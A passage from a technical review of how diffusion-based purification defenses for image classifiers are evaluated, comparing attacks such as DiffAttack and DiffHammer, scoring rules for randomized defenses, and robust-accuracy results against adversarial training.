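The generative model's training data seems to matter more. MEFA tested a purifier based on a discrete-time diffusion model with 100 denoising steps, trained on different image datasets. When trained on CIFAR-10, the purifier kept 35.5% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with outputs averaged over 50 purifications. When trained on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it kept 37.9%. When trained on pictures of food, it kept only 7.7%, though accuracy on clean images was still 82.8%. If the sampling procedure alone were obstructing the attack, the food model should have been about as hard to attack as the others.

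Stronger attacks also change which settings look best. Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with the help of weaker adjoint attacks, which led them to use too little noise. When Lee and Kim repeated the search with a stronger attack and a five-step purifier, accuracy under attack kept rising until about t* = 0.2. Li and colleagues found the same trend over a narrower range. Going from 0.1 to 0.15 raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

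### GDMP, ADP and energy-based purifiers

The original evaluations of GDMP and ADP used BPDA. ADP's chain is short enough for ordinary backpropagation, so Lee and Kim could attack it with exact gradients. ADP's accuracy was 66.9% under BPDA and 33.5% under their attack. DISCO, which is not a diffusion model, uses a small network to estimate each pixel's original colour. Its accuracy was 47.2% under BPDA and 0% under an attack using its real gradients.

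For GDMP, Lee and Kim used a surrogate with all four purification runs but only six denoising steps per run, compared with 36 in the defense. They tested GDMP without guidance and with each of its two kinds of guidance.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
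| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Structural similarity is by far the worst choice under the stronger attack, even though it looks best in the clean and BPDA columns, with the highest clean accuracy and almost no loss of robustness. BPDA ignores the pull back towards the attacked image, so its results could not show that guidance was restoring the attack.

Later tests of GDMP gave results similar to the middle row. Li and colleagues measured 22.1% with the larger classifier, and Kassis and colleagues measured 19.5% after including the gradients that pass through the guidance. These results are too close to rank, but all are more than 50 points below the BPDA figure.

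Lee and Kim found an exception to the advice that an attack should imitate the defense as closely as possible. They varied how many times the purifier repeated its cycle of adding and removing noise. The attack that worked best against one or two cycles computed gradients through the same number. But an attack through two cycles did better against three, and an attack through three did better against five. Gradients through more cycles may be noisier, so with a fixed amount of averaging, an attack through fewer cycles can give a more useful direction.

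MEFA tested a version of Hill and colleagues' energy-based purifier whose network had been retrained with smooth activations. Its accuracy fell 44 points, from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.1% under exact gradients. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it fell from 73.1% to 41.8%. The usual comparison, made in MEFA, sets the 6.1% against the 54.9% that Hill and colleagues reported under BPDA, but the 54.9% came from a different network.

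MEFA's appendix gives vanishing gradients as one reason the original network is hard to attack. The network's activation function, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative inputs by 0.05, so five such layers could shrink a gradient to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of its original size. Vanishing gradients cannot be the main reason, because the smooth replacement for leaky ReLU has a slope of only 0.02 for strongly negative inputs and could shrink a gradient even more. The missing second derivatives described earlier are a better explanation.

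The attack on the smooth network also weakens the argument that chaos protects long Langevin chains. MEFA differentiated through all 1,500 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and got gradients good enough to defeat the defense almost completely, so a chain of this length is not enough by itself to make gradients useless. MEFA does not report whether the retrained network is as chaotic as the original, so the argument could still hold for the original.

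### ImageNet

Evaluations on ImageNet, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, are weaker than those on CIFAR-10 because the images are larger. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 40.9% for DiffPure with the ResNet-50 classifier and 44.4% with the wider WideResNet-50-2. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% with ResNet-50 under PGD+EOT. Their result is only weak confirmation of the original figure, because their graphics card could hold at most ten runs of the denoising network, so their attack used surrogate gradients and took 20 steps instead of 200.

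MEFA took 50 steps with exact gradients and measured 24% with ResNet-50 and 33% with WideResNet-50-2, scoring one purification per image. It used only 100 images, so each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, but the gap of almost 15 points for ResNet-50 is still unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the exact gradients and how much from the extra steps.

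### How researchers tested newer purifiers

Lee and Kim criticized earlier tests and also proposed their own purifier. It adds and removes noise eight times, using less noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, they measured 55.8% robust accuracy, nine percentage points above DiffPure.

This figure is less certain than the one for DiffPure. The CIFAR-10 version takes 470 denoising steps, and the strongest attack they found used a surrogate with only seven steps. They tried six surrogates, which left accuracy between 55.8% and 62.7%, and reported the lowest result. That is careful practice, but none of the six came close to the full computation. An exact attack might lower the figure further, as one did for DiffPure.

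ADBM, the purifier proposed by Li and colleagues, had a stricter test. Its designers argue that an ordinary diffusion model is poorly suited to purification because it learns to restore noisy clean images, whereas a purifier receives noisy attacked ones. They therefore continue the model's training with images of the form

xₜ = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n + c(t) · δ

where x is the clean image, n is noise and δ is an adversarial change. The factor c(t) is

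c(t) = α(t\*) · (1 − α(t)) / [√α(t) · (1 − α(t\*))]

Purification starts at t\*, where c equals √α(t\*), so the noisy image contains the full attack. At t = 0, c is zero. The network learns to predict the noise plus a fraction of δ, and each denoising step removes some of both.

Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls to zero, a one-step version of the purifier returns the clean image exactly. But that loss is measured on training attacks, and a real attacker chooses the perturbation δ after training, so the proof gives no guarantee against new attacks.

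Under a 200-step attack with exact gradients, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%, both with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and five deterministic denoising steps. The 5.5-point difference is modest for 512 images. It is more convincing because ADBM, though trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, also did better by 5.3 points against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, and by 2.5 points against ℓ2 attacks. ADBM gives up one advantage of purification because its training needs both an attack and a classifier, but Li and colleagues found that a purifier trained with one classifier also worked with others.

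Other purifiers that their designers had presented as improvements also did poorly on the same test. Purify++ scored 43.8%, indistinguishable from DiffPure's score, and a method that adjusts the image to raise its likelihood under a diffusion model scored 13.3%.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, took the opposite approach to the memory problem and made the purifier shorter. NADD uses a newer kind of diffusion model that needs fewer than 40 steps, which they say allows full gradients during testing. It adds far more noise than DiffPure and prevents the image from drifting by pulling it back towards the input. Their update rule simplifies to

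x ← (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · (input + u)

where u is a random displacement whose length lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. The weight w decreases as the noise does, and the pull stops before the end. The minimum distance is meant to avoid GDMP's mistake of restoring the attack. But u is random and the attacker's change is still present in "input + u", so the displacement hides the attack without removing it. The pull also gives gradients a short path from the input to each step where it acts.

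NADD's main result is 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, above the 42.2% that Lee and Kim reported for their eight-cycle purifier under PGD+EOT. In Lee and Kim's tests on randomized purifiers, AutoAttack was the weaker attack. Nguyen and colleagues also ran PGD+EOT, but with only 20 steps on ImageNet. They state that their method does not rely on obfuscated gradients, yet conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on the diffusion model. An attack that fails because of this noise might succeed with more averaging or more steps, so a longer attack would be a fairer test.

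Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, removed the randomness instead. Their purifier searches near the input for an image x that minimises

R(x) = E ‖n + σ s(x + σn)‖²

Here n is Gaussian noise, σ is its strength and s is a score network. R is small when the network accurately predicts the noise added to x, which tends to happen near peaks of the data distribution. The search also requires R to stay low when x shifts slightly, to avoid narrow dips caused by errors in the network. Hoang and colleagues estimate the average with a fixed set of noise samples, so the same input always gives the same output. They assume that the attacker knows those samples.

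Because PurSAMERE is deterministic, evaluating it does not require EOT, and the score does not depend on a single random purification. A good gradient is still hard to get, because PurSAMERE is an iterative search and exact gradients through it require second derivatives of the score network. PixelDefend was also deterministic, and the gradient through its unrolled search was zero.

Hoang and colleagues report large gains over earlier purifiers under attacks that know all the random numbers. These figures are not comparable with the DiffPure figures in the first table, where the attacker did not know the random numbers. Hoang and colleagues say this kind of test gives "a reliable lower bound on the adversarial accuracy". A better-informed attacker can in principle do more damage, but the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack of that kind.

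### Comparison with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, adversarially trained classifiers now outperform DiffPure, reversing the ranking that Nie and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues tested four adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 classifiers with AutoAttack and measured accuracies under attack of 64.3% to 70.7%. With the same type of classifier, ADBM reached 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%. The best adversarially trained classifier, from 2023, leads ADBM by 23 points, far more than the sampling error.

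That classifier also relied on a diffusion model, which its designers used to generate about 50 million extra training images. So far, diffusion models have improved robustness against this attack more as a source of training data than as purifiers.

On ImageNet, how DiffPure compares with adversarial training depends on the evaluation. Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 39.1% for the best of three adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers and 38.7% for DiffPure with an ordinary ResNet-50. MEFA's figure of 24% for DiffPure would put it well behind, but that figure comes from a much smaller sample.

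Purifiers compare more favorably with adversarially trained classifiers when the attack differs from the one used in training. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an ℓ1 budget of 12. The classifier that had kept 70.7% accuracy fell to 29.0% under the ℓ2 attack and 8.5% under the ℓ1 attack, while DiffPure kept 60.8% and 44.3%. This supports one of the original arguments for purification, but the comparison leaves out classifiers trained against several norms at once. When Lee and Kim compared DiffPure with classifiers trained for ℓ2 attacks, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best trained classifier of the smaller type kept 86.1% and DiffPure kept 79.5%.

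Purifiers also look much stronger against attackers who cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that use only the system's outputs and one that transfers images from an undefended classifier. Across these attacks, DiffPure's accuracy averaged 92.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Under a gradient attack on SVHN, Lee and Kim measured 34.3% for DiffPure, and they cite 60.9% for an adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack. The two studies used somewhat different settings, but the difference in results is too large for that to be the main cause. Failed attacks without gradients are therefore weak evidence that a purifier will withstand attacks that use them.

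Adding purification to adversarially trained classifiers did not help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made these classifiers more robust, but when Lee and Kim repeated the test with a five-step purifier and exact gradients, accuracy under attack fell. One classifier scored 69.0% on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with t\* = 0.1, and 53.0% with t\* = 0.2. This classifier had been trained on attacked images, which look different from purified ones, and the purifier also gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

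## What robust accuracy means when the purifier is random

Most of the DiffPure results above come from purifying each attacked image once and checking the label. But DiffPure draws new noise every time, so purifying the same image again may give a different label. Each attacked image therefore has some probability of fooling the system, and evaluators have turned that probability into a score in different ways. On the same 256 images, the same type of attack left DiffPure with 17% accuracy under one scoring rule and 39% under another.

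### Three scoring rules

Let p be the probability that one purification of an attacked image leads to the wrong label. This probability varies from image to image, but repeated purifications of the same image are independent because the purifier generates fresh noise each time.

Single-draw accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly when it purifies each image once. If the system mislabels an image with probability p on a single draw, that image passes with probability 1 − p. This measure suits a service that gives an attacker only one attempt per image.

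Worst-of-N accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly in all of N purifications. If p is the probability of a wrong label after one purification, an image passes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This measure fits a service that blocks a user after N attempts, as a login system might. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of scoring for diffusion purifiers because evaluating a single purification understates the risk from resubmitted images.

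Many services set no such limit. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam or phishing filter may keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can send the same image until it gets through. N is then unlimited, and any image with p above zero eventually succeeds. At p = 1%, this takes 100 attempts on average.

Majority-vote accuracy applies when the defender purifies each input N times and returns the most frequent label. An image passes if that label is correct. Kassis and colleagues propose that defenders use this vote instead of a single purification, so that one unlucky draw can't decide the outcome.

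The table shows how much the rules differ for N = 10.

| Chance that one draw is wrong (p) | At least one of ten is wrong | At least six of ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 16.6% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 63.3% |

Four right labels can still win the vote against six wrong ones if the wrong ones split among several classes. Apart from five-to-five ties, the last column is therefore the highest possible failure rate for the vote.

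Single-draw accuracy does not determine the other two scores. Suppose it is 50%. If half the images always fail and the other half never do, all three scores are 50%. If every image instead has a 50% chance of failing on each draw, worst-of-10 accuracy is about 0.1%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the attacker's gain from resubmission the "Nag Factor". They compared random defenses with versions that reuse the same noise for every input. The random version's accuracy falls as N grows, because (1 − p)ᴺ is never greater than 1 − p, but the fixed version's accuracy does not, because it gives the same answer to every resubmission.

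### DiffPure and GDMP under resubmission and voting

Kassis and colleagues scored both purifiers under the second and third rules. They ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps, with exact gradients and the usual ℓ∞ budgets, on 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used ten purifications per score on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. WideResNet-50-2 and DeiT-S are ImageNet classifiers with different designs.

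| Dataset and classifier | Purifier | Clean, one draw | Attacked, worst-of-N | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 89.06% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 91.80% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 74.22% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 73.63% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 69.14% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

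These results rule out single purification as a defense wherever an attacker can retry freely. Voting helps, but accuracy under attack remains far below clean accuracy.

The worst-of-N column counts an image as correct only if all N purifications give the right label, while the clean column scores a single purification. With DiffPure on CIFAR-10, about 11% of single purifications of unattacked images give the wrong label. If every image had that same 11% chance, only 31% would be classified correctly on all ten purifications, even without an attack. The real figure must be higher, since some images fail almost always and others almost never. But part of the drop from 89% to 17% comes from using ten purifications instead of one, so a fair baseline would score the clean images on ten as well.

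The way Kassis and colleagues applied the rule also favours the attacker. They purified the current image ten times at every step of the attack and stopped at the first wrong label. A 100-step attack can therefore use 1,000 draws on one image, whereas a real attacker who is blocked after ten attempts gets ten. If an image has p = 0.5% throughout the attack, the probability of at least one failure is 99.3% in 1,000 draws but 4.9% in ten fresh draws. The 17% figure is therefore closer to a score for persistent resubmission than for a strict limit of ten attempts.

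The same effect applies to the vote, though less strongly. An image with p = 20% has a 0.6% chance of being misclassified by a single ten-run vote, but a 47% chance of being misclassified by at least one of a hundred such votes.

Larger votes are less likely to produce a wrong majority by chance. At p = 40%, increasing the number of draws from ten to 128 cuts that probability from 16.6% to about 1%. Kassis and colleagues tested votes of 128 on CIFAR-10. Although they also gave the attack more accurate gradients, accuracy under attack rose from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.8% to 32.81% for GDMP. On their hardware, purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds with one draw, 6.5 seconds with ten and 26.5 seconds with 128.

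DiffPure's worst-of-128 accuracy was 17.58%, almost the same as with ten draws. Each surviving image went through up to 12,800 purifications without failing, so its average failure rate during the attack was probably below 0.03%. About one image in six therefore withstood persistent resubmission, at least under this attack.

### When one lucky draw counts as a success

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* guards against the opposite error of counting an attack as successful at the first wrong label. It saves the attacked images, purifies each one many more times, and averages the classifier's outputs. This resembles a majority vote, except that confident outputs count for more than uncertain ones.

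Rescoring is also fast. For the energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. In MEFA's repeated trials on DiffPure, averaging 30 draws gave most of the stability gained by averaging 50.

MEFA applied this test to DiffAttack, Kang, Song and Li's attack on diffusion purifiers. The original evaluation of DiffAttack reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. On its own set of images, MEFA measured 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50. The difference between 46.88% and 55.49% may partly reflect the choice of images, but the difference between 55.49% and 61.57% comes from the scoring alone.

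More draws do not always raise accuracy. The table gives MEFA's results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the smaller WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

| Attack | One draw | Average of 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| BPDA, ℓ∞ | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DiffAttack, ℓ∞ | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| PGD with exact gradients, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| PGD from AutoAttack with exact gradients, ℓ∞ | 45.69% | 42.75% |

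Averaging makes each image's more common outcome reliable, so an image misclassified on 30% of its draws becomes reliably correct, and one misclassified on 70% becomes reliably wrong. In the first four rows, most borderline images are classified correctly on more than half of their draws, so averaging raises accuracy. Only the last attack caused enough images to be misclassified on more than half of their draws for averaging to lower accuracy. If an attack's success rate falls sharply after rescoring, many of its successes were lucky draws.

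Lucky draws also help explain why AutoAttack did worse than PGD against purifiers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a flaw in the version of AutoAttack meant for random defenses. It counts a candidate image as a success after one wrong label and keeps it, even if most other draws of the purifier would lead to the right label. They changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's measured accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% they measured with PGD.

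This better explains a result that Kassis and colleagues attributed to faulty gradients. They compared their own single-draw figure of 48.05% with the 62.11% from the flawed version of AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues measured 48.93% when they ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 samples per gradient, so their gradients were probably sound.

A second comparison between the two groups is also doubtful. Kassis and colleagues reran the corrected AutoAttack and reported 30.86% robust accuracy, about 25 points below Liu and colleagues' figure. But they counted an attack on an image as successful if any of 20 final purifications failed, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using the 20 purifications to choose which image to keep. Much of the gap may therefore come from the scoring rule.

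When evaluators combine several draws, their results agree well. MEFA measured 41.76% robust accuracy for DiffPure under plain PGD with 50 draws, and Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% with a vote over ten draws. The standard errors are about 2.2 points for MEFA's 510 images and 3.1 for Kassis and colleagues' 256, so the 2.3-point difference is well within sampling error. This is only approximate support, since the two groups used different classifiers, attacks and ways of combining draws.

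### Whether randomness or denoising does the work

Liu and colleagues argue that most of the robustness of diffusion purifiers comes from randomness rather than from denoising, which designers usually credit. To separate the two effects, they gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use at test time.

The purifier in their main test was built on DDPM, a standard discrete-time diffusion model. It adds noise once at the start and again at each denoising step. They attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 PGD steps and exact gradients, averaging over ten samples of any noise the attacker did not know.

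| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise from the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise hardly helped the attacker, but knowing all the random noise let the attacker remove nearly two thirds of the remaining accuracy. A second purifier, which denoises deterministically, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, because that was its only source of randomness. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid the most damaging attack directions and are poor at removing adversarial perturbations.

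The experiment shows that robustness depends on keeping the noise secret, but not that the purifier's true accuracy is 16.80% when the noise is secret. An attacker who knows the noise can tailor the change to one fixed function, while one who doesn't must find a change that works for many draws, which is harder even with perfect gradients. The 30-point gap is also partly due to a short attack. With 200 steps and 20 samples per gradient, accuracy with unknown noise fell to 41.02%.

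Liu and colleagues also tested whether one change to the input could work for many draws. They gave the attacker 128 possible sets of noise, and the attacker took a single FGSM step using the average gradient. The loss rose much less than when the attacker targeted one known set. They took this as evidence that no single direction is harmful for all draws.

A single-step attack is weak evidence for that claim. The longer attacks in MEFA and by Kassis and colleagues found changes that fooled DiffPure on average, or in a vote over ten draws, for about half of the images. Many images therefore have a change that works across most draws, but finding it takes a longer search.

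Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purified many slightly altered copies of an image and compared the variation caused by the alterations with the variation caused by the purifier's noise. The noise caused about 170 times as much variance, or about 13 times as much variation in distance. Purification expanded a cloud of images from an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 to 3.3 when the noise was random, but shrank it to 0.24 when the noise was fixed.

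The shrinkage shows that denoising reduces changes to the input, even though the purified image usually ends up further from the clean original than the attacked image was. But this test did not use the most harmful changes, and an attacker looks for the directions in which changes shrink least.

Yuezhang and Wei split measured robustness into the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise, which they consider genuine, and the rest, which they attribute to gradient masking. The split is useful for reporting results, but "gradient masking" is too strong a label for the second part. If no single change to the input works for most draws of the noise, the attack isn't failing because the gradient is masked, and the protection is real as long as the noise stays secret and the attacker cannot keep retrying.

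Lucas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that denoising supplies most of the robustness. They made DiffPure reuse the same noise for every input and measured 67% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD, compared with 88% with fresh noise. With three alternating sets of noise, accuracy was already as high as with fresh noise.

Their attack was probably too weak to support this. They used DiffPure's published code from before the exact-gradient evaluations, and 88% is about DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack had almost no effect on the random version. The ratio of 67 to 88 is therefore weak evidence of how much each part of the purifier contributes. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component. If they left the noise in the denoising steps random, their test corresponds to the second row of the table above, where the attacker gained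 little.

These experiments show that a purifier can be attacked whether its noise is fresh or fixed. With fresh noise, an attacker can resubmit the same image and get another chance to succeed each time. Fixed noise prevents this, but an attacker who learns the noise can tailor an attack to it. Deriving the noise from the image would not stop repeated attempts, because changing one pixel value by one level would produce a new draw. Voting over many fresh draws reduces both risks but requires more computation for every input.

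### How many samples an attack needs

An attacker who does not know the noise relies on EOT, which averages gradients over random samples. The number of samples can change the measured accuracy as much as the choice of gradient method does. When Liu and colleagues increased the samples per step from one to ten in a 20-step PGD attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.04% to 55.96%, and GDMP's from 53.13% to 40.97%.

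Kassis and colleagues measured the remaining noise in the gradient. For one CIFAR-10 image purified with DiffPure, they computed the averaged gradient 20 times and compared the results. The differences shrank quickly as more samples went into each average, and levelled off at around 64 samples. Most earlier attacks had used 10 to 20.

More samples also bring the attack closer to the direction that an attacker with full knowledge of the noise would choose, but only up to a limit. A simple model shows why. Suppose the gradients from any two draws have the same length and a cosine similarity of ρ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity between an average of M gradients and the gradient for a new draw is then about

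ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.1, the similarity is 0.10 for one sample, 0.23 for ten and 0.30 for 64. Its limit, as the number of samples grows, is √ρ, or about 0.32. Averaging removes the sampling error but does not reveal which noise the purifier will draw. Liu and colleagues measured the same pattern. As they added samples, the similarity rose and the accuracy fell, both by less and less.

Yuezhang and Wei are referring to this limit when they write that EOT cannot remove the effect of randomness. The limit also affects how to interpret experiments that add more noise to a purifier. Liu and colleagues inserted an extra random correction into DiffPure's denoising steps, which raised accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 59.77% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%. They presented the higher accuracy under attack as a gain in robustness, but they used ten samples per gradient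 in both cases. Noisier gradients need more samples for the same precision, so some or all of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

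## Attacks aimed at the purification process itself

The attacks described so far treat the purifier as one long function in front of the classifier and try to raise the classifier's loss on the purified image, with the gradient passing back through the denoising steps. DiffAttack and DiffHammer, two attacks on diffusion purifiers, also target the purification process itself. DiffAttack tries to divert the denoising path so that the purifier reconstructs a different image. DiffHammer concentrates on the random purification paths that a single perturbation can fool together.

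DiffAttack and DiffHammer both argued that the ordinary classification loss was not enough, DiffAttack because the loss's gradient vanishes or explodes, and DiffHammer because averaging over random paths cancels the gradient out. Kassis and colleagues later tested both arguments by rerunning the attacks with corrected gradients.

### DiffAttack: a loss during denoising

The classification loss acts only at the end of the chain, so its gradient must pass back through every denoising step. Kang and colleagues wanted a gradient signal from earlier in the chain. They considered attaching classifiers to the partly denoised images, but an ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on noisy images, and training one for each noise level would take too much computation, so they chose a loss that needs no classifier.

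Let xₜ be the attacked image after noising to time t, and let x′ₜ be the image that the denoising process reaches at the same time on its way back. The deviated-reconstruction loss is the average distance d between them:

L_dev = E[ a(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

The average runs over evenly sampled times and several purifications, and a(t) is a weight, which was the same for all sampled times. The attack then maximizes

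L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

where L_cls is the classification loss and λ sets the weight of the new term. Soon after denoising starts, x′ₜ depends on the input through only a few steps, so a gradient that begins there has less opportunity to vanish. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the new term does not repair the gradient of L_cls. They expect it to help because a badly reconstructed image is more likely to be misclassified.

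That expectation is not always justified. In the Gaussian example above, the purifier multiplies a change to the input by a factor m, so the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction grows with (1 − m)². At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, the loss therefore pushes about 90 times harder along a direction where almost none of a change survives than along one where 90% survives, although an attacker needs changes that survive. A real denoising network is not linear, and a large deviation may come from a mistake that changes the image's class, but the loss does not favour such mistakes.

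Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to show that raising L_dev makes the score network less accurate. It bounds the total variation distance between the noised images and their reconstructions, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. One term of the bound is

√( 2 − 2 exp( −‖δ‖² / (8(1 − α(t))) ) )

For a full ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ‖δ‖ is about 3.5, and 1 − α(t) is at most 0.104 at DiffPure's setting, so the term is about 1.41. Since the distance cannot exceed 1, the bound holds however accurate the score network is, and the theorem does not establish the intended link for attacks of this size.

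The second part of DiffAttack is "segment-wise" backpropagation, a form of checkpointing. With a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary backpropagation used 38.8 GB for 20 denoising steps and ran out of memory at 30. The segment-wise version used 2.9 GB at 30 steps and 3.9 GB at 1,000. Kang and colleagues found that the two methods ran at almost the same speed when both fit in memory.

### What DiffAttack's results can be attributed to

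DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy well below the level that Nie and colleagues had measured with adjoint gradients.

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 78.58% | 64.06% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
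| ImageNet, DeiT-S | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 43.18% | 32.81% |

It is hard to tell how much of this drop the new loss caused. Kang and colleagues present segment-wise gradients as part of the attack, which would mean that the gradient method changed along with the loss, but Kassis and colleagues report that DiffAttack's evaluation of DiffPure kept the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack used only the classification loss and left the same classifier at 46.8% accuracy under the same budget, so better gradients alone were enough to produce a drop of this size.

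The most direct test would be to run DiffAttack with λ = 0, but Kang and colleagues report only three positive values. Accuracy was 54.7% with λ = 0.1, 46.9% with λ = 1 and 53.1% with λ = 10. These differences are evidence against complete vanishing. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack uses only the sign of each derivative. If the classification gradient had been zero, changing λ would only have rescaled the other term, and the attack would have taken steps in the same directions. The evidence is not conclusive, because λ also affects when the attack shortens its steps and which image it keeps.

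Kang and colleagues also found that applying the loss at evenly spread times worked better than applying it only near the noisy end of the chain or only near the clean end, so a short route for the gradient is not all that matters. Images near the noisy end are only a few steps from the input, but there is little to gain there because denoising starts from the noised image itself, and the noising and denoising paths have hardly separated.

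A third experiment varied how much noise the purifier adds. On ImageNet, accuracy under DiffAttack rose from 12.5% with 50 denoising steps to 28.1% with 150, then fell to 26.8% with 200. Kang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with short chains to gradients being easier to compute through them. But a chain of 50 steps also starts from less noise, which hides less of the attack. When Li and colleagues held the noise constant on CIFAR-10, their deterministic purifier was no easier to attack with one step than with a hundred.

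### DiffHammer: choosing among random paths

EOT averages gradients over many random purifications. Wang and colleagues, who designed DiffHammer, argue that this works only if most of those purifications share a weakness that one perturbation can exploit. In their notation, S₁ is the largest set of purifications of an image that a single perturbation can fool, and S₀ is the rest. Gradients from S₀ point in other directions and can cancel the useful gradients from S₁, a problem Wang and colleagues call the "gradient dilemma".

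Suppose the attacker controls a single number r. On 60% of paths the loss is −(r − 1)², and the classifier fails if r is above 0.5. On the other 40% the loss is −(r + 1)², and the classifier fails if r is below −0.5. The average loss is highest at r = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, where the attack succeeds on none of the paths. An attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose r = 1 and succeed on 60% of them. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups whose losses are dome-shaped and whose best perturbations are far enough apart.

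The example depends on the choice of loss as well as on averaging. If the attacker averaged the probability of a wrong label instead of these unbounded losses, the perturbation that maximized the average would by definition be the best one for a single draw. A gradient search might still get stuck before finding it, so the dilemma can arise in practice, but because of the difficulty of the search rather than a limit on what averaging can achieve.

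DiffHammer selects its paths with a version of expectation maximization, a standard method that alternates between guessing group membership and optimizing for the guessed group. Each iteration has four stages:

1. The attacker purifies the current image ten times and records the classifier's loss Lᵢ and its gradient vᵢ at each purified image.
2. The attacker looks for a shift Δ that would fool as many of the ten as possible, using the straight-line prediction Lᵢ + Δᵀvᵢ for each new loss.
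3. Each path receives a weight qᵢ, its predicted chance of failing after that shift.
4. The attacker combines the gradients using these weights and takes an ordinary attack step.

The first three stages need no backpropagation through the purifier. For the fourth, an exact calculation would need ten backward passes, one for each path. DiffHammer replaces them with one, a shortcut called gradient grafting:

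Σᵢ qᵢ Jᵢᵀ vᵢ ≈ Ĵᵀ Σᵢ qᵢ vᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the whole purifier on path i, and Ĵ is the Jacobian on one representative path, chosen because an attack on it should also work on the others. Grafting assumes that the Jacobians are similar, which is in slight tension with the premise that different paths need different perturbations. Both can be true if the paths differ mostly in the classifier's gradients vᵢ.

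Wang and colleagues compared the shortcut with computing all ten backward passes, which lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Omitting the purifier's Jacobian, as BPDA does, raised average accuracy by 27 points, so the Jacobian contained information that the attack needed.

### DiffHammer's results and the evidence for a dilemma

Wang and colleagues tested DiffHammer on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives both the average accuracy over ten purifications and the worst-of-ten accuracy.

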